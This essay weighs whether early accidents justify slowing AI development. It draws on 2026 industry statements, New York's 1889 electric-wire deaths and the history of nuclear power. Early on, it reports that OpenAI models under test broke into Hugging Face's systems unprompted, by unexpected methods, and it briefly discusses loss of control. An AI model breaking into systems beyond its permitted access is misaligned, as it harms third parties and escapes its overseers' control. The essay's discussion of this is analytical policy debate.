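# Do early accidents justify slowing a transformative technology?

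## What does the argument from early accidents claim?

The argument from early accidents is a defence of developing a powerful technology quickly. Its defenders accept that the technology will hurt people while its hazards and safeguards are still poorly understood. They hold that this harm is no reason to slow down, because people learn from it and the later gains are far larger. Electricity and nuclear power are their usual examples. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought part of the argument back into public debate at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference.

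*Altman says AI accidents are coming* (The News International, 2026) reports that Altman called some accidents "unavoidable with new technology". Two months earlier, models that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman called this the worst accident OpenAI had seen, according to *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026).

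Altman's conclusion was fairly modest. He said AI companies should copy aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules. They should report accidents openly and learn from each one. They should also keep "alignment and safety and monitoring" ahead of what their models can do (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), and be willing to slow down "if they cannot do so". Gizchina's *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable* (2026) states the condition slightly more strongly, saying that laboratories should be ready to slow down or stop when they cannot control the risks.

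So on Altman's view, safety work falling behind would justify a slowdown, but an accident alone would not. An accident matters mainly as a sign of whether safety work has fallen behind. Altman seems to have expected the companies to make that judgment. 赵, in *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, reports his view that they can improve their models safely without outside compulsion. In the same conversation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026), Altman was "very confident" that the industry could do this without significant harm to people at large. That confidence is consistent with unavoidable accidents only if those accidents stay small.

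### The argument in steps

Altman did not set out a complete argument on stage. Assembled from what various defenders of fast development have said, it runs as follows:

1. Powerful technologies cause disasters in their early years.
2. People cannot avoid these disasters.
3. The disasters teach people how to make the technology safe.
4. The technology's benefits exceed the harm.
5. AI is a technology of this kind.
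6. Therefore early AI accidents do not justify slowing AI down.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) defends the claim about benefits most forcefully. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the economic value it creates, while the other 98% goes to everyone else. That figure doesn't measure how much of the harm also falls on everyone else, and Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objected that Andreessen ignores or belittles the evidence of such harm.

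*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a more careful case that AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet, which they call transformative but "normal". They contrast this view with treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. A reader who rejects their classification can accept everything the argument from early accidents says about electricity and still deny that it applies to AI.

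Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not yet follow. The premise about benefits compares having the technology with never having it, whereas a slowdown delays some benefits and may prevent some harm. A slowdown is worthwhile whenever the harm it prevents is greater than the value people lose by waiting, however large the total benefits are. To use invented numbers, a technology that will bring benefits worth 1,000 and early harm worth 50 is worth having. If a year's delay would forfeit 20 of the benefits and prevent 30 of the harm, the delay is worthwhile too. Defenders of speed therefore need a further premise, that the value lost by waiting is greater than the harm prevented. Andreessen asserts this premise, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is true.

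The word "unavoidable" is similarly ambiguous. Accidents may come with use, so that a certain number of people will suffer for every thousand machines, however slowly the machines are introduced. In that case, a slowdown only postpones the harm. Or accidents may come from using machines faster than engineers can understand them, in which case a slower pace would prevent some of them. The slogan that new technologies always have accidents is compatible with both explanations.

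### Two uses of history

Defenders of fast development cite electricity as a technology that benefited society because people tolerated its accidents. Jones (2024), in *The AI panic looks a lot like early criticism of electricity*, recalls the decade after Thomas Edison's light bulb, when companies strung live wires above city streets and an 1889 article in the *New York Tribune* called the wires "a fearful source of death". Jones says the fear was reasonable because exposed wires did kill people. Education, regulation and safety measures by businesses then let people live with electricity and enjoy it.

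Regulation is on that list, which complicates the example. Jones quotes the Harvard law professor Noah Feldman, who thinks electricity is "probably the most regulated industry in U.S. history" and takes it as proof that regulation and growth can go together. Electricity is good evidence against giving up a technology because it kills people early on, but much weaker evidence against regulating it or delaying it while someone works out the rules.

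Nuclear power is the opposite example, of a society that slowed down and lost. Andreessen describes nuclear fission as a "silver bullet" for clean energy, notes that President Richard Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and blames their absence on "bad ideas" that "effectively outlawed fission." He adds that people invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian nuclear power. The principle roughly requires the makers of a new technology to show that it is safe before they spread it. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday’s nuclear power opposition*, applies the story to AI. It relies on figures from a Rational Optimist Society newsletter, according to which the United States went from one reactor in 1957 to 112 by 1990, regulations raised the cost of atomic energy ninefold, and the country approved no new plant for the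 next 30 years.

The nuclear case seems the more relevant of the two, because it concerns a slowdown and the harm it did. But the opinion piece blames bureaucrats and never mentions an accident. To draw a lesson about accidents from nuclear power, its author would have to show that accidents led to the rules and that the rules led to the stagnation. Even people who dislike the rules disagree about the second link. In *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, agrees that regulators and local opponents did damage, but also lists competition from natural gas and flat demand for electricity, and says that the three are hard to rank. Builders finished two of the fourteen American reactors licensed for construction during the hoped-for "nuclear renaissance" of the 2000s.

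Other writers take different lessons from the same industry. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, recommends that AI companies learn from it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

### The opposing argument

People who want a slowdown also reason from early accidents. Their argument has steps of its own:

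1. An early accident is evidence about how dangerous a technology is and how well its makers understand it.
2. If the makers are about to build a much more powerful version, that evidence bears on the next version as well.
3. Some dangers do not allow a second attempt, because the harm is irreversible: nobody can undo or contain it afterwards.
4. Trial and error cannot make a technology safe against such dangers, so the safeguards have to work the first time.
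5. Therefore, where early accidents suggest that a danger of this sort is near and the safeguards are not ready, they justify slowing down.

*'Hit the Brakes'* (Conley, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reasoned partly in this way when he called on companies to pace the improvement of their models in light of recent cyberattacks by AI models. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has warned about the irreversible case. For AI, it would most likely mean loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system.

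How strong is an accident as evidence? That depends on how surprising it is. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a technology is very dangerous, once an accident has happened, are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

P(accident | very dangerous) ÷ P(accident | mildly dangerous)

If some accident was almost certain either way, both probabilities are close to 1, the ratio is close to 1, and news of the accident should change few minds. This is the strongest argument a defender of speed can make from calling accidents "unavoidable", though it applies only to the bare fact that something went wrong. The details can be far more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. In the Hugging Face case, Gizchina reports, OpenAI said that its models had used methods their developers did not expect, and nobody had told them to break in. But an accident that engineers predicted, caught early and contained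 is some evidence that the safeguards work.

The argument for slowing AI has other weak points. Its supporters need to show that irreversible harm is a real possibility, and an intrusion into one company's servers does not show that on its own. Their argument also depends on people spending the extra time on safety and on the slowdown reaching the developers who matter. The Washington Examiner piece challenges this last condition, citing China and arguing that the United States can regulate its own data centres but cannot "declare a global timeout".

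The two arguments are compatible for many accidents. Someone can think that trial and error was the right way to make wiring safe but the wrong way to find out whether people can control a superintelligent machine. Altman seems to hold a similar view. In October 2026 he told a Politico podcast that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, but not "the really catastrophic risk", according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The remaining dispute is over which kind of accident AI is likely to produce and whether the small ones will come first.

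### Distinctions that the debate tends to blur

A proposal to slow a technology may apply to its development (making it more capable), its deployment (putting it into use), or both. Electricity killed people during deployment, through wires already in service. The Hugging Face incident happened while OpenAI was testing a model on a benchmark, so slower sales of AI products would not have prevented it. Amodei called for slower development. Delay at either stage could cause many of the losses Andreessen fears, such as cures that arrive late.

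A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in pace, and it need not stop any activity. A pause is a slowdown that stops a stated activity for a time or until people have met a stated condition, and a ban stops it with no planned end. Senator Bernie Sanders, whom Conley quotes, asked for both a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Defenders of speed often argue against a ban, which is the easiest measure to oppose, but their conclusion that accidents do not justify slowing down must also hold for the mildest slowdown.

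Misuse is when someone uses a technology to do harm on purpose, whereas nobody intends the harm in an accident. Altman's October remarks don't separate the two. He said he would not give up the benefits of AI for a world with no major hacks, no misuse and "zero scams", and he argued that severe limits on access would deny people power over their own future. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, since limiting access is an obvious way to prevent misuse and obviously restricts liberty. It has little bearing on a model that breaks out of a test inside the company that built it, because no member of the public loses any liberty when OpenAI builds a stronger sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it tests its models.

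The argument also moves from calling a harm unavoidable, which is a factual claim, to calling it acceptable, which is a value judgement. *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (Wittasek, 2026) recounts how the legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to raise the question of acceptability with first-year law students. He asked them to imagine an evil god offering people a gift that would make their lives more agreeable, but for which a thousand young people, picked by lot, would die each year. Almost every student turned it down. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which by his figure was killing about 55,000 Americans a year.

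The car is an awkward example for both sides. Society plainly accepted it, which suggests that people tolerate far more deaths from a useful machine than they admit when asked in advance. But the American toll in 2024 was 39,254, well below Calabresi's figure, and Americans did not give up driving to get there. Many of the deaths that had seemed an unavoidable result of having cars were therefore preventable. About 7,000 of the people killed in 2024 were on foot, so someone else was getting the benefit of the car at that moment.

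Altman told Politico that people should accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand", which is quite a demanding standard. Early accidents happen while hazards are still poorly understood, so some of the accidents he calls unavoidable may well not meet it.

### Who stood where in autumn 2026

Altman did not always argue for speed. When workers at leading AI companies called for a slowdown in July 2026, he and other industry leaders said they supported pacing the advance of AI's capabilities, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he also agreed with Amodei's call in September. By October he was stressing that the world should accept some bad things, short of catastrophe.

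According to Fortune's *Safety* page, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, rejected an industry-wide slowdown because he thought market forces and competition would push companies to make their models safe. Gizchina reports that he also said the risk of legal action already gives companies strong reasons to improve safety. This is trial and error in which companies learn from courts and customers, and it assumes that a company and its victims will still be around to settle any claims.

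David Sacks, who advises the president on science and technology, answered the calls to "pace the frontier" on X. He told developers to "go ahead" and stop "pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was apparently daring companies that want to slow down to do so voluntarily, since they don't need a government to make them.

Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reported that Vice President JD Vance told reporters every technology carries risks but "I don’t think Americans should be scared of anything". Vance said the administration wanted to regulate intelligently, and he suspected a "Trojan horse" when AI companies begged the government to regulate them. A year earlier he had compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, a weapon "dangerous in the wrong hands", which is a worry about misuse rather than accidents.

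President Donald Trump shifted his position slightly within a few weeks. On 14 September he dismissed the push for guardrails, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Two weeks later AI executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, signed an agreement on voluntary standards at the White House. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the agreement falls short of Amodei's proposal for a regulator modelled on the FAA, with the power to order tests and audits and to keep unsafe models off the market. In early October Congress had still not passed a law on AI.

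## Did early deaths from electricity slow its spread?

In October 1889, after a series of deaths from overhead wires, New York City turned off more than a thousand electric lights, and many of its streets stayed dark that winter. Electricity kept spreading in New York and elsewhere. Both sides of the argument about early accidents can therefore cite the episode, since the shutoff suggests that people did not put up with the deaths and the continued spread suggests that they did.

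### The wires over New York

New York's first electric streetlights were arc lamps, which produce light when a current jumps between two carbon rods. The Brush company opened a central station in 1880, and by 1886 more than 1,500 arc lamps lit the streets, according to a City University of New York history of the blizzard of 1888. Thomas Edison had buried insulated cable downtown in 1882 for his indoor lighting system, but hanging wires from poles was much cheaper. Competing companies rarely shared poles. Their lighting wires ran among telegraph, telephone, fire-alarm and stock-ticker wires, and about a third of all the wires belonged to companies that no longer existed.

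New York State had tried to get rid of overhead wires years before the most famous deaths, as a state court recounted in its 1889 ruling in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*. An 1884 law told companies in the largest cities to bury their wires by 1 November 1885, which soon proved impossible. Further laws in 1885 and 1887 created a Board of Electrical Control to oversee the building of underground conduits for cables. Once a conduit was ready in a street, the owners of the wires above it had 90 days to move them.

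New York's laws requiring companies to bury their wires had little effect. According to CUNY, whenever the city tried to enforce them, businessmen such as Jay Gould, the head of the telegraph company Western Union, won an injunction. A blizzard in March 1888 tore down many lines. That spring the wires killed several people, including a 15-year-old boy who touched a broken telegraph line carrying current from a lighting company's wire. On 15 April 1889 the federal Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York upheld the burial laws in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of City of New York*.

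Poles were already coming down by then. Minutes of the street lighting commission, printed in New York's official journal, the City Record, show that part of Broadway lost its Brush lamps that spring when workers cut down the company's poles. A rival, the United States Illuminating Company, was testing an underground cable there and kept ten lamps burning.

According to the same minutes, Brush offered in July 1889 to run street lamps for 35 cents each per night from overhead wires, or 45 cents from underground ones. If that difference applied to all of the roughly 370 lamps Brush meant to supply from overhead, burying their wires for safety would have added about $13,500 a year to the city's bill. The companies were also under pressure to keep prices low, since another bidder asked only 20 cents a lamp for some streets.

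### Why the wires killed

An electric shock does its harm through the current that passes through the body, and the size of the current depends on the voltage and on the resistance in its path:

current = voltage ÷ resistance

If someone gripping a wire has a resistance of 2,000 ohms, a 110-volt supply like Edison's would push about 0.055 amperes through them, and a 2,000-volt arc-light wire would push 1 ampere. A fraction of an ampere through the chest can stop the heart from pumping. The body's actual resistance varies a great deal, and wet skin lowers it.

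Companies chose these voltages to save money, as Edison explained in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, a November 1889 article. They usually put forty 50-volt arc lamps on one circuit, which therefore needed 2,000 volts. Four circuits of ten lamps would have needed only 500 volts each but, by his estimate, two and a half times as much copper.

The insulation on New York's lines was poor when new, and weather made it worse. One electrician thought it about as useful as a rag covered in molasses. Where it had worn away, a high-voltage wire could electrify any otherwise harmless wire that touched it, so even people who had nothing to do with electric lighting were in danger.

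Edison's system used direct current, which flows in one direction. The system that George Westinghouse brought to market in 1886 used alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Its great advantage was the transformer, which can raise the voltage to send power a long way through thin wires and then lower it before it enters a house. Millard judges in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* that alternating current had "distinct safety disadvantages" but could carry power efficiently over long distances through relatively cheap wires.

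Edison argued that alternating current was more dangerous than direct current even at the same voltage. He cited experiments by the French scientist Arsène d'Arsonval in which an alternating-current machine killed animals above about 120 volts, while a 420-volt battery killed them only after the current was repeatedly interrupted. On this account, nerves respond mainly to changes in the current. Edison estimated that a direct supply at 2,000 volts normally varied by about 300 volts, while an alternating supply swung from 2,000 volts in one direction to 2,000 volts in the other. Alternating current also makes muscles clench, so a hand cannot let go of the wire.

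He was broadly right about equal voltages, but this mattered less for street lighting than he implied, because some arc systems ran on direct current, and he classed direct current at 2,000 volts as "dangerous to life".

### The death of John Feeks and the dark streets

On 22 October 1889, Harold Brown, an electrical engineer who campaigned against alternating current, wrote to Edison about six deaths from electricity in New York in about five weeks. He listed a superintendent at a lighting company, a fruit dealer, two linemen from lighting companies, a Western Union lineman called John Feeks, and a man whose occupation he did not give.

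On 9 October, two days before Feeks died, the Board of Electrical Control resolved that companies must stop using overhead lighting wires until its expert certified them as safe. The next day the New York Sun's *Mayor Grant Right* reported that Mayor Hugh Grant thought no insulation could make the wires safe, and that Edison agreed.

Shells and Pebbles' *Wired Fears* (2024) describes Feeks's death on 11 October. He had climbed a telegraph pole on a busy Manhattan street at lunchtime to untangle some wires. Telegraph wires carried low voltages, so he wore no rubber gloves, and instead of rubber boots he wore boots with metal climbing spikes. But the night before, a few blocks away, strong winds had blown one of the tangled wires against a high-voltage street-light wire. Feeks slipped, grabbed a wire and was electrocuted. His body gave off sparks in front of a large crowd and hung there for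 more than an hour before another lineman took it down.

The next day the mayor ordered the commissioner of public works to remove every badly insulated lighting wire in the city. At dusk on 14 October the arc lights were off, as Jonnes (2004) recounts in *New York City's First Blackout*. Feeks's death probably explains why the city acted so quickly on the board's resolution. Popular accounts tend to credit his death with the blackout itself, but it cannot explain the resolution, which the board passed before he died.

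The lighting companies went to court, complaining that the board had refused to let them repair their wires and that the commissioner was taking down sound wires along with defective ones. A judge issued an injunction barring the commissioner from removing a defective wire until he had given its owner written notice and reasonable time to repair it.

In December the New York Supreme Court reversed the injunction on appeal, writing that "human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure". The judges said that if the board had wrongly refused permits, the companies could have asked a court to make it grant them, but had made "not the slightest effort" to do so. The dispute over repairs had in any case ended in August. The companies also wanted notice of defects because they had invested so much, but the judges thought companies should inspect their own wires.

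The ruling was still fairly limited. The city could remove a dangerous wire at once, but no more wire than necessary. Companies could keep safe overhead wires until the subways were ready for them. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett added that when a harmless thing becomes dangerous through misuse, the remedy is to stop the misuse and leave the structure standing. But he said the city could shut down a whole system if it was as plainly and immediately dangerous as a great fire or a pestilence.

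Workers then cut down the lines. The city had built too few underground conduits to replace them, so many streets stayed dark until spring. Lieutenant John Millis, who had studied the waterfront lamps for the city, had reported that the waterfront needed bright light to prevent crime and help crews load ships. Any robberies and falls in the unlit streets were also harms of the halt, but they are much harder to count than electrocutions.

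### Edison's campaign against alternating current

Journalists wanted Edison's opinion at once. Clarke, a newspaper editor who had seen Feeks die, wrote to Edison that same day, saying the accident would make anything he had to say "most opportune". Edison's letter of 14 October to the North American Review repeats a telegram in which the magazine's editor, Lloyd Bryce, pressed him to write quickly because the public would soon forget the circumstances. Edison promoted his own low-voltage system and described the dangers of the others in *Electricity Made Safe*, a New York World interview of 20 October.

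In the article that Bryce had asked for, Edison went further, writing, "My personal desire would be to prohibit entirely the use of alternating currents." He also opposed burying high-voltage wires, because he thought insulation would fail underground too and the deaths would move into manholes, houses and shops. He wanted a legal limit on voltage instead, set at 600 or 700 volts for direct current. He could not confidently call any voltage safe for alternating current.

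This limit would have shut down Westinghouse's business but left Edison's New York network unaffected, since that network never exceeded 220 volts. It would also have allowed electric railways, which Edison's company later began to supply. In a letter to Hargis and Eastin that December, he said that the 500 volts on a trolley wire were "not dangerous to life", although that voltage can kill.

Edison's company was also secretly helping Brown, who had killed dogs in public demonstrations to show that alternating current was the deadlier kind. He prepared the demonstrations in Edison's laboratory. In August 1889 the New York Sun published letters stolen from Brown's office, which showed that Edison's company had paid him $5,000 to buy Westinghouse generators for the state's electric chair. Their use there would associate a competitor's product with executions. Brown said that Westinghouse's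 systems had caused 30 deaths, but a trade magazine, the Electrical Engineer, investigated and could attribute at most two to them.

Still, Edison seems to have believed much of what he said. In a private letter of November 1886, long before the public campaign, he predicted that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. He also gave some sensible advice. He pointed out that cities had made steam boilers safe by limiting their pressure and inspecting them regularly, and he suggested treating electrical pressure the same way.

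A competitor who calls for restraint can be right about the danger but wrong about the remedy. The wires were deadly and their insulation decayed, as Edison said, but low voltage was not the only way to protect the public, because engineers later made high-voltage alternating current safe enough for general use. Edison's motive was a good reason to check his claims, and the most useful check was how tightly his proposed rule would bind his own company. Anyone who shares JD Vance's suspicion of AI companies that ask for regulation could check the same thing.

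### The remedies that lasted

New York buried its wires, and the mass deaths that Edison predicted did not follow, though his concern about insulation had some merit. Electrical Review's *Big Apple a live wire* (2004) reports that a woman died of an electric shock while walking her dog in the East Village. The utility, Con Edison, said it had found stray voltages in 157 of the 100,000 street-lighting columns it had inspected. Burying the wires greatly reduced the danger, but the cables still need maintenance.

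Other lasting safeguards came from fire insurers, who had started work well before Feeks died. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued rules for electrical installations, and insurers charged less for buildings that followed them. The same concern with fire led to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. It examined wires, switches, sockets and other parts, and in 1898 it published a list of the fittings it approved. A year earlier, engineers and professional bodies had agreed on a National Electrical Code, which later became the basis for government rules.

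Britain put safety rules into law sooner. Its Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let the Board of Trade, a government department, make safety regulations that bound every licensed supplier. Edison quoted the act with approval.

Rules for wiring buildings did little to protect linemen. Feeks was not wearing his protective equipment because he thought telegraph wires were harmless, and the lineman who took down his body wore all of it. Besides equipment, linemen needed training and a firm rule to treat every wire as live. Linemen and other electrical workers founded a national union in 1891, and it pressed for apprenticeships and safer work.

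The deaths of 1889 did much to bring about only one of these remedies, the burial of New York's wires, and the law requiring it was already five years old.

### How many people died?

The surviving figures are poor. Edison wrote of "a record of nearly one hundred deaths" without giving the period or the area. The Worcester Spy, a Massachusetts newspaper, said on 15 October 1889 that electric-light wires were killing two or three men a week, or about 100 to 150 a year. At that rate, a single year's deaths would have exceeded Edison's entire record, even though he had every reason to quote a high number. Brown listed six deaths in New York in five weeks, a rate of more than sixty a year, but those were the worst weeks anyone could remember.

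Westinghouse had the opposite incentive to Edison. In his reply, he compared five accidental electrocutions in one year with 87 deaths from streetcars and gas lighting. The comparison is fair for total harm but less fair for risk, because many more people used gas and streetcars than lived or worked near a high-voltage wire.

These figures cannot give a death rate for linemen or for the public because they do not include the number of people exposed. Edison thought that most of the dead had worked for lighting or telegraph companies and that fewer were pedestrians. If he was right, most victims had taken a job that carried some danger, though that is not quite the same as consenting to the danger of high voltage. Feeks, for example, worked for a telegraph company and had no reason to expect 2,000 volts.

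Electric light replaced gas lighting, which also "really was dangerous," according to a writer who has published a book on the period. In the same interview, carried by Pocket, the writer says that people took to electricity almost immediately. If electric light was safer, keeping gas for longer would also have killed people, though nobody in 1889 had the figures to work out how many.

### What stopped and what continued

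New York stopped only the use of badly insulated high-voltage wires above its streets. The order did not apply to Edison's underground network, other cities or the engineers who were improving alternating current. The city therefore stopped part of the deployment of electricity but did not restrict its development.

People still wanted electric light. In the spring and summer of 1889, a year after the first cluster of deaths, aldermen, residents and a police captain asked the lighting commission for more electric lamps. The commission shelved several requests because its budget had run out. Lower cost also helped electric light. One company calculated that its 26 electric lamps cost the city about $3,320 a year, compared with $3,770 for the 130 gas lamps they replaced.

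Fear rose sharply after Feeks died. Shells and Pebbles cites a January 1890 report in the World that New Yorkers were destroying their telephones and throwing them away. But Sullivan (1995), in *Fearing electricity*, concludes that most New Yorkers "found it impossible to give up electrical technology" despite their fear.

The electrical industry does not appear to have retreated after the panic. At the end of 1887, Edison's direct-current business had 121 power stations and Westinghouse had 68 that used alternating current. Bills to limit voltage narrowly failed in Ohio and Virginia. In October 1890, a year after the blackout, Edison's own manufacturing company began developing alternating-current equipment. A merger in 1892 created General Electric, which sold alternating-current systems. Westinghouse lit the Chicago world's fair of 1893 and won most of the contract for the power station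 at Niagara Falls.

The halt probably delayed New York's arc lighting by one winter plus however long the companies took to rebuild underground. Its effect on the country as a whole was probably too small to detect. These estimates were made without yearly counts of lamps or customers in New York and in similar cities that had no halt, which a historian would need to measure the delay properly. A shortage of money had a clearer effect. By 1890 Westinghouse was so short of cash that he had to suspend work on an alternating-current motor.

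Evidence from other places suggests that safety rules need not slow the spread of electricity. Chicago and most European cities already required companies to bury high-voltage lines, and Chicago had not fallen behind in electrification by 1893. Share prices from 1882 show almost no effect of regulation on the industry's troubled start in Britain, which is the usual counterexample because it regulated early and electrified slowly. Bad decisions by the leading company seem to explain more of the trouble. Regulation did do harm later, when local authorities' control of supply hindered larger power systems, but that had little to do with safety rules.

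Defenders of speed are right that society tolerated the accidents, up to a point. The legislature ordered the wires underground in 1884, but most of them stayed up for another five years, and people died. The delay saved the companies the cost of burying the wires but left linemen and pedestrians at risk. The toleration ended in October 1889, when the city chose to accept dark streets for a while instead.

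Accidents did force restrictions, but mainly by making the city enforce a law it already had. The court noted that fatal accidents had drawn attention to the state of the wires. If the city had built its subways on time and the companies had moved into them street by street, New York could have had safe wires without a blackout. Much of the harm from the halt therefore came from the earlier delay. A remedy existed before Feeks's death, as Edison's cables had been running under lower Manhattan since 1882.

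## Did accidents slow nuclear power, and what did the slowdown cost?

The slowdown in nuclear power lasted for decades, while New York's blackout of 1889 held back one kind of electric light for about a winter. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in the next four years. Marc Andreessen and others who oppose slowing AI cite this history as a warning that fear of accidents can do more harm than the accidents themselves. The warning holds only if accidents caused the slowdown and the slowdown did more harm than it prevented. In the United States, accidents explain only part of the slowdown. The evidence of harm is stronger, especially for Germany, where the government closed reactors that were already running.

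### Five accidents

A nuclear reactor splits atoms to make heat, which a power station uses to drive a generator. The fuel keeps giving off heat for days after the reaction stops. If cooling fails, the fuel can melt and radioactive material can escape.

In October 1957, fuel caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, in a reactor that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. Operators had been heating the reactor's graphite blocks to release energy that had built up inside them. Filters on the chimney caught much of the radioactive material, and the government had milk from nearby farms poured away for several weeks. Nobody died at the time, but British researchers have since estimated that the fire would eventually cause about 30 to 100 fatal cancers.

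SL-1 was a small experimental US Army reactor in the Idaho desert. Its control rods absorbed the particles that keep a nuclear reaction going. On 3 January 1961, during maintenance, a worker lifted the central rod by hand much further than the job required. Power surged within a fraction of a second, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three men on duty. The site was remote, so the public received very little radiation.

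The accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A strong containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, and nobody died at the time. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that people in the area received an average dose of 17 microsieverts, less than two days of natural background radiation. The largest dose outside the plant was about 830 microsieverts, roughly the same as two mammograms. The sociologist Charles Perrow later built his theory of "normal accidents" on this case.

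On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a safety test. They had switched off several safety systems and were keeping the reactor at low power, where its design made it unstable. In this type of reactor, boiling cooling water sped up the nuclear reaction, which boiled more water. Power surged, and explosions destroyed the building, which had no containment like the one at Three Mile Island. A fire then spread radioactive material across Europe for about nine days. Two workers died that night, and 28 plant staff and emergency workers died of radiation sickness in the following months.

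On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A tsunami of up to 14 metres then came over the plant's 5.7-metre sea wall and flooded the backup generators in the basement. Without cooling, three reactors melted down. Radiation killed nobody at the time. Poberejsky and Gex point out that the Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and faced waves of similar height, but it stood on higher ground behind a 14.7-metre wall and shut down safely. The chairman of Japan's investigation commission called Fukushima "a profoundly manmade disaster", so Fukushima is a poor example of an unavoidable accident.

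### Why estimates of later deaths differ

Estimates of deaths from Chernobyl range from dozens to many thousands, even among United Nations bodies. The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, attributed 43 deaths to radiation by 2006, according to *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013). Radiation sickness caused 28 of these deaths, and thyroid cancer, diagnosed in 6,000 people, caused the other 15. In 2005, a group of UN agencies that included the World Health Organization (WHO) projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. A year later, the WHO included several million more people from less contaminated areas and projected about 9,000 deaths. Its cancer research agency projected about 16,000 across all of Europe by 2065.

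These figures differ partly because UNSCEAR counted deaths that doctors could trace to radiation, while the WHO predicted future ones, and partly because the predictions cover different populations. The main scientific disagreement is about very small doses. Many projections assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose is:

expected deaths = number of people × average dose in sieverts × risk of death per sievert

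Regulators commonly assume a fatal cancer risk of about 5% per sievert, proportional to dose. If a million people each receive 0.001 sieverts, this gives 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50 deaths. If doses below some threshold are harmless, the true number may be zero. Roughly 200,000 of those million people would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect another 50. UNSCEAR declines to project deaths at such low doses because it considers the uncertainty too great. Kharecha and Hansen also doubt that risk remains proportional to dose at these levels.

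UNSCEAR does not expect the Fukushima accident to cause any detectable rise in cancer among residents. The WHO estimated in 2013 that lifetime cancer risk had risen slightly for people in the most contaminated places. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a Cato Institute research brief by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, cites a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. By those figures, the evacuation killed about nine times as many people as the radiation will. But the evacuees would have received higher doses if they had stayed, so the comparison does not show that nobody should have left.

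### What stopped American reactor orders

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counted the reactors that American utilities ordered and cancelled each year:

| Year | Ordered | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
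| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

New orders fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities made 52 of the 100 cancellations before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) find that 40% of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

The main reason was that demand for electricity began to grow more slowly. A utility orders a reactor to meet the demand it expects about a decade later. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, regional forecasters expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more, enough to double it in about ten years. Then the Arab oil embargo of 1973 raised fuel prices and slowed the economy. By 1981, the forecasts for the following decade had fallen to between 1.8% and 4.2% a year. At 3%, demand takes more than 23 years to double.

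Utilities had already ordered plants to meet the faster growth in demand that had been forecast. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, they had postponed 70 reactors by the end of September 1974. They usually aimed for 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand required, but Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, calculate that the surplus reached 35% in 1975 and stayed at 30% or more until at least 1984. When forecasts were still high, President Nixon had hoped for 1,000 plants by 2000.

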